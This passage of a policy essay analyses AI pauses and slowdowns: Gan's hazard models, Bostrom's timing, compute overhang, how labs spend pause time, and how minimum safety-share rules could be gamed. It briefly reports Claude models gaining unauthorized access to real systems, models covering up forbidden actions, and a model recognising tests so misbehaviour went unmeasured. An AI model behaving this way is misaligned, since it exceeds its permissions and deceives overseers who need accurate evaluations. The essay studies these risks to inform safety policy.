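| Slowdown with the same finishing date | 19.9 months | 3.4 months |

The slowdown gives researchers about 60% more time with the more capable models than the pause does. The pause gives them less time with those models than full speed would, or the same 2.9 months if compute stopped growing during the pause. The calculation supports Davidson for research that needs strong models, but theoretical work that needs no model gains about five months either way.

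More time with strong models also means more exposure to danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of each advance to a stronger model. A slowdown adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, apart from the effect of what researchers learn. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues. Gan shows that slower development can therefore increase the risk if safety research doesn't lower it fast enough.

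In Gan's main scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown that delays the final milestone by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If it is more dangerous, catching up after a pause could increase the risk instead.

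When safety research does work, neither a slowdown nor a pause is clearly better. Across Gan's ten sets of assumptions about that research, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which slows development, lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moved the freed compute into safety research lowered it by 21 to 68 points. The two policies give safety research different amounts of compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pace of development. The main scenario also assumes that safety research is equally productive with weak and strong models, which Belrose denies.

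There are practical arguments for both a slowdown and a complete halt. A 2026 forum post proposed slowing AI development so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years, and continuing at that rate until superintelligence. Governments would not have to choose when to start or end a pause. One commenter replied that the right speed is just as hard to choose, and that a complete halt is simpler to write into law and enforce. Another worried that even slow, steady progress might always keep the most advanced systems ahead of what people understand.

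*We're Not Ready* describes alternating between pauses and limited advances. Each pause would end once it was clear how to advance AI some distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another would begin before AI went any further. Researchers would get a new model to study after each advance, and slow research agendas would gain time from every pause. But governments would have to agree on the size of each advance and then halt development again, just after companies and customers had seen from a stronger model what they could gain by continuing.

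## Is a month of delay worth more early or late?

Companies and governments can probably sustain a delay for only a limited time, so they have to choose when to use it. They could slow down now, while models are weaker, or continue until AI is almost dangerous and stop then. The better choice depends mainly on how much more researchers can learn from stronger models and how dangerous those models are in the meantime.

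### The case for a late delay

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues compared two ways of gaining a year. In the first, AI advances normally until a test shows that a company's nearly finished model is misaligned, and the company slows down and warns its rivals. In the second, progress is slower throughout, for instance because companies publish less of their research. Both give the field more time for research that must be done in sequence, more researchers and a better understanding of the problem, but only the first gives researchers an extra year with strong AI assistants and with knowledge of how the dangerous systems will work.

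An early slowdown also provides more researchers, even though the field is smaller now, because any delay moves the last year before the deadline to a later date, when the field will have had longer to grow. A late delay is worth more only for the benefits that depend on how capable AI is rather than on the date.

Grace recorded a bolder version of the argument, which is to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. This works only if people can tell when AI is about to become dangerous and can still stop at that point.

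### The case for an early delay

A safety method that carries over to stronger models makes every later model less dangerous. If researchers find it late, companies will already have taken some of the risky steps without it. A late pause also means keeping a very capable model around for months, and the Hugging Face incident showed that such a model can do harm even if nobody releases it.

A late pause may also never happen, because as their models improve, companies will have more to gain from continuing. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

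### How much is a month worth?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan turns these arguments into a formula for the 18 months after AI fully automates software engineering. Gan defines a catastrophe as people permanently losing control of AI.

Let h be the state hazard of the current model per month, and k the step hazard of each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge, S, is a stock that research builds up and that reduces both hazards. If the company gains g units of capability per month, the total hazard per month is

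(h + k · g) · e^(−S).

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard from both the current model and later ones. The monthly hazards add up to a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose a company pauses briefly and then continues exactly as it would have done. During the pause g is zero, so the only danger is the state hazard of the current model. Let w be this hazard per month, after allowing for safety knowledge. Meanwhile, research adds m per month to the stock of knowledge, which lowers all later hazard by a fraction of about m. If A is the total hazard still ahead, this saves about m times A. The net value of a month is therefore

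v = mA − w.

At the start of the period, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which makes m about 0.086. The hazard ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The first model is fairly safe, so a month of waiting adds only 0.002 to the hazard. The value of a month is then 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, and a one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

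Gan's formulas give these values for later months:

| Month | Hazard saved by research (mA) | Hazard of waiting (w) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month of delay falls slowly at first because most of the danger is still ahead, with three quarters of it in the last three months. It turns negative at month 15.9 because by then the current model is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. This date moves by about a month either way depending on how much compute safety research gets during the pause.

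In this model, a month of delay is worth the most early on, but a month at the end of the first year still has three quarters of that value. Saving the delay for the last few weeks is a serious mistake.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The AI Futures Project judged that the period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that requiring companies to make safety cases would lower the chance to about 40%. Gan treats that requirement as a 12-month pause at the start and chooses m, the productivity of research, so that the pause has this effect. The high value of an early month is therefore partly an assumption.

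Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe much lower, at 5 to 10%. If the chance is 10% at full speed and research is equally productive, a month of delay at the start lowers it by about 0.8 percentage points. That is still close to the top of the range Carlsmith required from a whole year of delay. The value of a month still turns negative at month 15.9, because A and w shrink in the same proportion.

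Month 0 is also still in the future if AI has yet to fully automate software engineering. The model compares dates only within a short and dangerous period, so it does not show whether a pause before that period would be even better.

### When would a later start be better?

Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and findings from weak models might stop applying as the models change. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capabilities compute to safety research.

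| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

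Starting far into the period is best only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost. Even then, starting at once loses only about 3 points. By contrast, if productivity stays the same and all knowledge carries over, Gan's formula implies that waiting until month 9.2 loses about 9 points. A government that thought the two cases equally likely would therefore do better to start at once than to wait until then.

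Slower AI progress strengthens the case for waiting. If the period lasts 36 months, losing half of the early knowledge is enough to move the best time to start the delay to month 21.3. If productivity also triples, the best time is month 26.1, and starting immediately loses about 6 points.

Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained in the last weeks before that point keeps reducing it afterwards. Gan studies a rule that requires companies to do AI research with older models, which slows progress mostly near the end. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 percentage points in the main scenario, but by 30 if the danger continues.

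A government that also promises to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed limit has fewer possible start dates for a pause. If the limit is 0.15, productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, a 12-month pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Any earlier, and too little of the knowledge still applies when the most dangerous models arrive; any later, and the company has already exceeded the limit.

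### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. Waiting has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and safe superintelligence might save many of them. He compares the choice to deciding when to have risky surgery for a disease that is fatal without treatment. A patient may wait for a better surgeon, but could die first.

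In his simplest model of timing, people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Waiting is worthwhile while research lowers the risk fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. Let μ be the yearly death rate now, ν the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research lowers the risk. The best time to launch is when the chance that AI kills everyone has fallen to

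(μ − ν)/(μ + r).

If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and this threshold is 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is 9.4 years. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is 3.4% and the best wait is 3.9 years. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting then lowers the risk only slightly.

The 19% threshold is so high because the calculation leaves out future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out to save space. A rough version of that analysis could assume that the only downside of waiting is the risk to civilization from other threats, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1% a year. If research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year, the threshold then falls to about 1%, and the best wait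 when starting from a 50% risk rises to about 38 years. How much weight future generations get can therefore matter more to a slow research agenda than any detail of timing.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. Until artificial general intelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how the real one will work. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, research lowers the risk by 5 or 10% a year before the system exists, at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months afterward, and by 25% a year for the following year. Progress then slows to its earlier rate for five years, and eventually to 2% a year.

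A 3.6-month pause lowers the risk by about 30% if it starts when the system is finished, but by at most 3% if it comes before then.

In one scenario, the system is five years away and research lowers the risk by 10% a year until then. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 3 years if it is 80%. If the risk is 20% and people could also speed up development, they should build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom's strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then take more time before launching it.

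The exact lengths deserve little weight because many of the best pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where the assumed phases end.

Bostrom also considers safety tests during the pause. People can then launch sooner if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In the same scenario, but with the initial risk unknown, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

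Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about late research. Bostrom assumes that research becomes more than ten times as productive once the system exists, while in Gan's most favourable case for waiting it becomes only three times as productive. In Bostrom's main scenarios, the finished system adds no danger until people launch it, whereas in Gan's model, pausing at month 17 carries a risk of about 17% per month. Bostrom's late pause is attractive only if researchers can safely contain a very capable system while they study it, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that they can.

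### Compute overhang

Compute overhang can make the delay from an early pause much shorter than the pause itself. Suppose a company needs 36 units of research to reach dangerous AI. Because it keeps adding chips, it can do 1 unit a month in the first year, 2 a month in the second and 4 a month in the third. Without a pause, it finishes after 24 months. If it pauses research for the first year but keeps adding chips, it finishes after 27 months, a delay of only 3 months.

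The 12-month pause moves the deadline by only three months. The company also completes the last third of the research in three months instead of six, so researchers have half as long with the strongest models. People who favour a late delay object to an early pause partly for this reason. Grace lists a related argument against slowing down, which is that faster progress now may force slower progress later.

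In Gan's model, an early pause can lower the risk of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait, but the faster advance afterwards removes 0.201. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the wait adds more hazard than the faster advance removes. A pause that starts at month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

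These results assume that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. After the pause, the company advances at least 35% faster at every level of capability. If the hazard of each step rose in proportion to speed, the faster progress would add at least 0.24 to the total hazard. The pause removes only 0.173, so an early pause would increase the risk.

Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control the technology any more. Governments could avoid most of the overhang by limiting chips as well as models, as Forethought prefers. Without an overhang, the deadline would move by about the full length of the pause.

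### What timing means for slow agendas

Researchers can develop a theory of agency without a frontier model, so if they start now, their chance of finishing in time depends only on when the deadline falls. A year of delay therefore helps them about as much early as late. With a six-year delay, the slow agenda in the earlier example has a 50% chance of finishing in time if researchers start today, but only a 10% chance if they wait until the delay begins in four years.

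Timing matters more if AI speeds up the agenda. In the earlier example with a fivefold speed-up after three years, an extra year after the speed-up began raised the chance of success from 30% to 80%. An extra year before it raises the chance only to 40%, because it postpones AI's help as well as the deadline. Supporters of a slow agenda who expect AI to do much of the work therefore have a reason to prefer late delay.

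A pause of the same length can also cause more delay if it starts later. With the overhang in Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by 5.2 months, while one that starts at month 12 delays it by about 9.3. But the later pause only helps if it happens and people are still in control when it begins. If the chance of that is below about 56%, the early pause gives slow research more time on average.

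Gan's formula can undervalue a month for this kind of research. It assumes that each month of work immediately makes later models a little safer, but an unfinished theory may provide no protection. In that case m is zero, and the formula counts the month as a pure loss. In Gan's scenario, a finished theory that halved all later hazard would add as much safety knowledge at once as about eight months of ordinary research. The month that let researchers finish it in time would be worth far more than the months before it, and nobody can know in advance which month that will be.

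## Would the time be spent on safety research?

During a pause, a company could put its chips and staff into alignment research, but it could also use them to serve more customers or prepare for the next round of development. In Gan's model of the 18 months after AI fully automates software engineering, this choice matters as much as the length of the pause.

### Four uses of the same pause

Suppose a company pauses for 12 months at the start of the period and then develops AI along exactly the path it would have followed anyway. By Gan's formulas, the total hazard is

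H = A · e^(−12m) + w · (1 − e^(−12m))/m.

The first term is the hazard still ahead, A = 1.386, reduced by what researchers learn during the pause. The second is the danger of keeping the current model in use for the year. This danger starts at w = 0.00235 per month and falls as safety knowledge grows. Only m, the safety knowledge gained per month, depends on how the company uses its compute.

At full speed, the company in the model puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. If safety research stays at 5% during the pause, m is 0.0861. A year at that rate multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40%. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

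| Use of the 12-month pause | Knowledge per month (m) | Hazard after the pause | Hazard of waiting | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 1.386 | 0 | 75% |
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | 1.386 | 0.028 | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 0.043 | 0.827 | 0.022 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 0.086 | 0.493 | 0.018 | 40% |
| Freed research compute goes to safety | 0.186 | 0.149 | 0.011 | 15% |

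To bring the chance of catastrophe down to 40%, a company would have to pause for about 25 months if it used all its compute to serve customers, but only about five and a half months if it used the freed compute for safety research.

These percentages illustrate the model and do not predict real risks. The 75% and 40% come from forecasters' judgments, and the gaps between the other rows depend on an untested assumption. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn from watching models in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute it gets. Eleven times as much safety compute therefore produces 2.16 times as much safety knowledge overall.

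If nine tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, the last row would be 33% and the customers row would be 43%, so how the pause was used would matter much less. If all learning needed dedicated compute, those rows would be 5% and 76%.

More safety research can also lower the risk without a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to study a company that raises safety research's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% for the whole period. The company takes the extra compute from customers and keeps capabilities research on schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls to 58%, about the same as after a year-long pause in which all compute serves customers. If the company concentrates the extra safety research at the start, when it protects against nearly all of the later danger, the chance falls to 51% with the same total compute taken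 from customers.

### What Anthropic did with its delay

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run mainly to improve security and alignment, and it already had specific problems to work on. Over the summer, its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the causes were poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

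According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work for the indefinite future, and was now moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), which do much of the work of making frontier models more capable. Each transfer therefore shifts labor from capabilities to safety.

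This is better evidence of how Anthropic is using the time than the postponement itself, which might have coincided with a natural gap between training runs. But it is unclear how many of the 100 will do alignment research. Better security keeps thieves from running a model and safeguards stop customers from misusing it, but neither makes the model pursue the right goals.

Other research continued. Amodei wrote in a footnote, quoted by Rojas, that smaller-scale research would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland's estimate that six weeks of postponement gains only two or three days is probably compatible with this, because Amodei was writing about when the next model will be ready and Lifland about when AI reaches a dangerous level.

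Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. It has promised to extend the delay in January if progress on safety and security is too slow. This ties the length of the delay to the progress made during it, although Anthropic itself will decide whether that progress is enough.

### How much goes to safety now?

Companies publish little about how many of their staff work on safety. One of the few public counts dates from August 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told *Fortune* that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that departures had reduced them to about 16.

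Staff numbers are also a less reliable measure of research capacity than they used to be. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A hundred researchers with plenty of compute for their agents could do far more than a hundred without it. But people still have to judge the results, and even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Experienced researchers who can tell good alignment work from bad may be the scarcest resource.

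Agents may also do worse on safety research than on other work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matching tasks presented as capabilities research.

The best public figures on compute separate only what serves paying customers from everything else. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic's accounts, from the registration statement for its stock market listing, imply that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than serving paying customers. That share includes research, model development, internal use and free users, with no separate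 figure for safety research.

None of these figures shows what share goes to safety. Gan's model assumes its 5%, and Larsen and Dean's example uses 4% for research without capability gains as an illustration. In 2024, a group of prominent researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If all of Anthropic's 73% were research, a third of that would be about 24% of its compute, nearly five times the share Gan assumes.

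Even a small change in the share of compute spent on safety research would involve a lot of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, so one percentage point is worth about $8 billion.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a public commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. It set up a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

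Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The promise had included no yearly amounts and no outside auditor, so nobody outside OpenAI could show that the company was falling behind.

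Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would also have covered a shrinking share of the company's compute. The promise was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, and that compute was doubling roughly every seven months. After two years at that rate, OpenAI would have about eleven times as much, and the promised amount would be less than 2% of the total. A commitment meant to last through a pause should therefore be a share of whatever compute the company has at the time.

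### What companies would gain by using the time differently

The simplest alternative to using the compute for safety research during a pause is to sell it. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and 11 days later the company announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model. It now has shareholders, and it would presumably still have to pay its very large compute bills during a pause.

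Much of the compute freed by a pause would probably be sold to customers. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its compute in the registration statement as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or customers, and that demand has historically exceeded supply. Serving more customers during a pause would bring in revenue immediately, while work on a theory of agency has no customers paying for it directly. But Anthropic also warned investors that some of its infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs if those changed. Chips that work better for training than for serving customers would cost the company less to give to safety research.

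If a pause covers only large training runs, a company could also use the time to look for better algorithms through small experiments, then apply everything it finds in the first large run afterwards. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If that reading is right, a year spent improving algorithms is worth more to the company than a year of most safety research.

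Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except by letting in outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic postponed a training run and moved its staff without waiting for anyone else. A company's statements to investors are therefore an imperfect guide to what it will do, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a year-long one.

Companies will also want to be in a strong position when development resumes. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards better safety practices, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing for this reason makes others race too, both on safety practices and towards superintelligence. A company that believes its lead makes the world safer would have an extra reason to spend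 a pause protecting it.

### After the pause

A company's choices when it restarts can also matter a good deal. In Gan's model, compute quadruples during a 12-month pause. Research speed depends on the amount of compute used rather than the share, so the company can return to its original pace with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. It can use the rest to serve customers or do more safety research.

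If the company instead puts half of its enlarged compute back into capabilities research after the pause, it goes faster than before and loses some of the benefit. The chance of catastrophe is then 20% for a 12-month pause that starts a month and a half into the period and moves the freed compute to safety research. It is 15% for the pause in the table, after which the company keeps to its original pace.

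Under the most cautious policy Gan considers, a company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then uses just enough for capabilities research to keep the old pace and puts the rest into safety. That leaves only a 2% chance of catastrophe, but customers get nothing for 30 months. Under a less cautious policy, the company spends seven and a half months entirely on safety research, then gives 21% of its compute to capabilities, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, and customers lose about half the value of the services they would have had over two years, but only 4.1% over five.

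No company would choose even the cheaper version under ordinary competition. But it shows that a rule that covers only the pause may leave out some of the most useful months for safety research, when the company has far more compute than it needs to return to its old pace.

### What biologists did with two pauses

Biologists have paused some of their research more than once because it might be dangerous. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or DNA from animal viruses that cause cancer. The halt was voluntary, but laboratories widely observed it.

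In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with precautions that depended on the danger of each experiment. For some experiments, they wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but no suitable strain existed yet. Roy Curtiss and colleagues at the University of Alabama in Birmingham then built one, a form of *E. coli* called χ1776, which needed special nutrients and was very sensitive to bile. The US National Institutes of Health approved it in 1976 for experiments that required this protection.

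The halt lasted only about seven months, and Curtiss's group did most of its work on the strain afterwards. It helped that certain experiments still could not go ahead without the strain, so the scientists who most wanted to do them had a strong interest in someone finishing the safety work, rather than in waiting for a date to pass.

A longer pause began four decades later, in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, an advisory board held public meetings, and the government wrote a procedure for reviewing future proposals. Before funding became available again in December 2017, the National Institutes of Health had allowed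 about half of the affected projects to continue as exceptions.

The three years went mainly into making rules, chiefly the review procedure. That may have been the right use of the time, since the government lacked an adequate way to decide which experiments to fund. But the pause didn't require researchers to develop safer methods before resuming, and it produced nothing comparable to Curtiss's strain.

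AI companies would find the 1970s example hard to copy. Curtiss's group could test whether the bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but there is no agreed test of whether an alignment method will work on a much stronger model. Recombinant DNA also had little commercial value in 1974, so laboratories lost less by waiting than AI companies would. The condition for resuming is the useful part of the example, because it gave people who wanted to move ahead a reason to care about safety research.

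### Rules that tie the time to its use

A government could require safety research directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest a 25% minimum, which would be five times the share in Gan's model and would not require the company to completely stop developing AI.

Rules differ in what a government has to check, as Gan sets out:

| Rule | What a regulator has to observe |
|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | Whether any compute trains or improves models |
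| Pause, with freed compute in safety research | Whether capabilities research has stopped and whether the safety compute really does safety research |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | How the company classifies its compute, and whether it publishes its safety research |
| Limit on monthly risk | The risk itself |

The pause that is easier to check is less useful. In the earlier comparison, it left a 57% chance of catastrophe, compared with 15% if the freed compute went to safety research. A government in a hurry might reasonably start with the simple rule, but it would lose much of the benefit by keeping it for the whole pause.

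It also has to decide where the compute for safety should come from. In Gan's model, taking it from capabilities research becomes less harmful to customers once that research uses more than 64% of the total, even if a company can later use all the freed compute to serve them. Anthropic's 73% is above this threshold, but that figure includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capabilities research alone could be below 64%.

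### How companies could get around a minimum share

The most obvious way to cheat is to label capabilities research as safety research. Some work really is both, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but would count all mixed work as capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues would instead rely on publication, with limited exceptions.

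Larsen and Dean's definition gives a company less reason to do alignment research that also improves its products, because that work uses up its allowance for capabilities. Lifland and colleagues' rule gives it more reason to do such research, but publishing the results could speed up other developers, including those in countries without the rule. Larsen and Dean's stricter definition is better if the main aim is to slow progress overall, while publication is better if the main worry is that a company will secretly get ahead.

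In Gan's model, whether safety research also advances capabilities matters more than how productive it is. Gan tests a regulator who must choose fixed shares for safety research before knowing which of 13 descriptions of that research is true. In the ten where safety research does not advance capabilities, the resulting risk is within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest that fixed shares could achieve with full knowledge. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points in one of Gan's main cases. A government could therefore set a minimum share without waiting to learn how well safety research works, but it would benefit a lot from auditors who can recognize capabilities research labeled as safety research.

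A company could also obey the rule and still waste the time. It could fill its safety share with large, repetitive experiments and leave its best researchers working on capabilities. Auditors can count hours on chips, but they can learn little from that about whether the research is good. If the company had to publish its results, other scientists could notice poor research, but only after the compute had been used. A government could reduce this problem by reserving part of the safety share for outside researchers who choose their own projects.

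A company could also exploit exceptions to the publication rule. Some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as ways for a model to avoid monitoring. If the company decides what is too dangerous, it can keep its most valuable results secret by claiming they are dangerous. To prevent this, outside reviewers would have to see the withheld work and judge whether secrecy is justified, which brings back the difficult classification that the publication rule was supposed to avoid.

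A minimum share could be combined with a condition for resuming, like the one used in biology in the 1970s. For example, a company might have to show an independent tester that its monitoring catches a known kind of sabotage before it trains a stronger model. Using up chips would not be enough to pass, and the company's staff would want the safety work to succeed. But the company would concentrate on whatever the test measured, so the tester would have to keep some cases secret and change them between models.

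## Would slow agendas get any of it?

A company could put a quarter of its compute into safety research during a pause and still make no progress on a theory of agency, because most of its safety researchers would have more urgent work. For example, the employees Anthropic moved to alignment and security in 2026 are unlikely to start with a project that wouldn't produce useful results until the 2030s.

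The effort left for slow research depends partly on how often new models arrive. Suppose a safety team of 50 people needs 40 person-years to test each new model and repair its faults. If the company finishes one model a year, ten people are free for slow research. If it finishes one every two years, 30 are free, three times as many. But the team could instead do twice as much work on each model, which would again leave only ten people free.

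### The planning problem

Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and a research programme needs ten years. A six-year delay is enough if the programme starts now. But suppose a government grants the delay six weeks at a time, 52 times in a row. At the start of each extension, the director of a research group can count on only four years and six weeks. A ten-year programme never looks possible, so the group spends the whole period on projects that fit into four years. The delay still adds up to six years, but nobody has developed the theory that the ten-year programme was meant to produce.

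The group could gamble on the renewals. If each has a 95% chance, the chance of getting all 51 is about 7%. For a 50% chance of getting them all, each renewal would need a nearly 99% chance.

Slow research therefore needs a delay of known length, announced early. In the earlier example, waiting for a six-year delay to begin cut the slow agenda's chance of success from 50% to 10%. Stable funding also matters, because even if the delay is secure, a one-year grant does little to cover the risk a young researcher takes by spending years learning an unusual field.

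Short renewals do less harm if long research divides into short steps. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that long-term progress generally does, and that research with regular feedback advances faster for the same effort. A commenter on a 2024 strategy update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), however, says conceptual progress often looks to outsiders like one person doing something strange, until that person publishes work that suddenly makes sense to everyone else. The commenter's examples are Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Such a researcher may have little to show when a grant comes up for renewal, so short promises would be worst for the work that most needs serial time.

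### Research groups have already turned to faster work

The main project of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a long-term attempt to explain fully how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

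Most of the reasons concern present problems. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning may miss more. This makes tools that inspect a model's internal activity more urgent. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

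Amodei wrote in an earlier essay about the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. A pause would give his company's researchers more time to try and fewer new models to investigate. It would not make fully explaining a model easier, and the researchers might reasonably stay with the work that is going well.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, partly because it was disappointed with its progress towards complete explanation. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into recognisable concepts. It later concluded that it would have progressed much faster if it had tested the method on useful tasks instead of measuring how accurately the method reproduced the network's activity.

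The team's favourite example of the new approach is Anthropic's testing of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, but they were able to suppress this recognition by adjusting its internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%.

Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values results within two to five, in case powerful AI arrives that soon. But it would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, so a delay alone would probably not make these researchers pursue complete explanations again.

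Both teams may have given up on a full explanation too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together at random. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the wider claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, a full explanation could be much closer than the two teams believe, and a modest delay could help researchers a great deal in reaching it. However, knowing what each neuron responds to is not yet enough to predict what a model will do over a long task.

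At MIRI, lack of time was a more direct cause. MIRI focused on mathematical theories of agency from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares had concluded that the second effort had largely failed. In 2023, the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough, and had become more doubtful that technical work would have time to succeed unless policy provided more of it. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers expected artificial general intelligence in less than ten years, and the median estimate was nine years.

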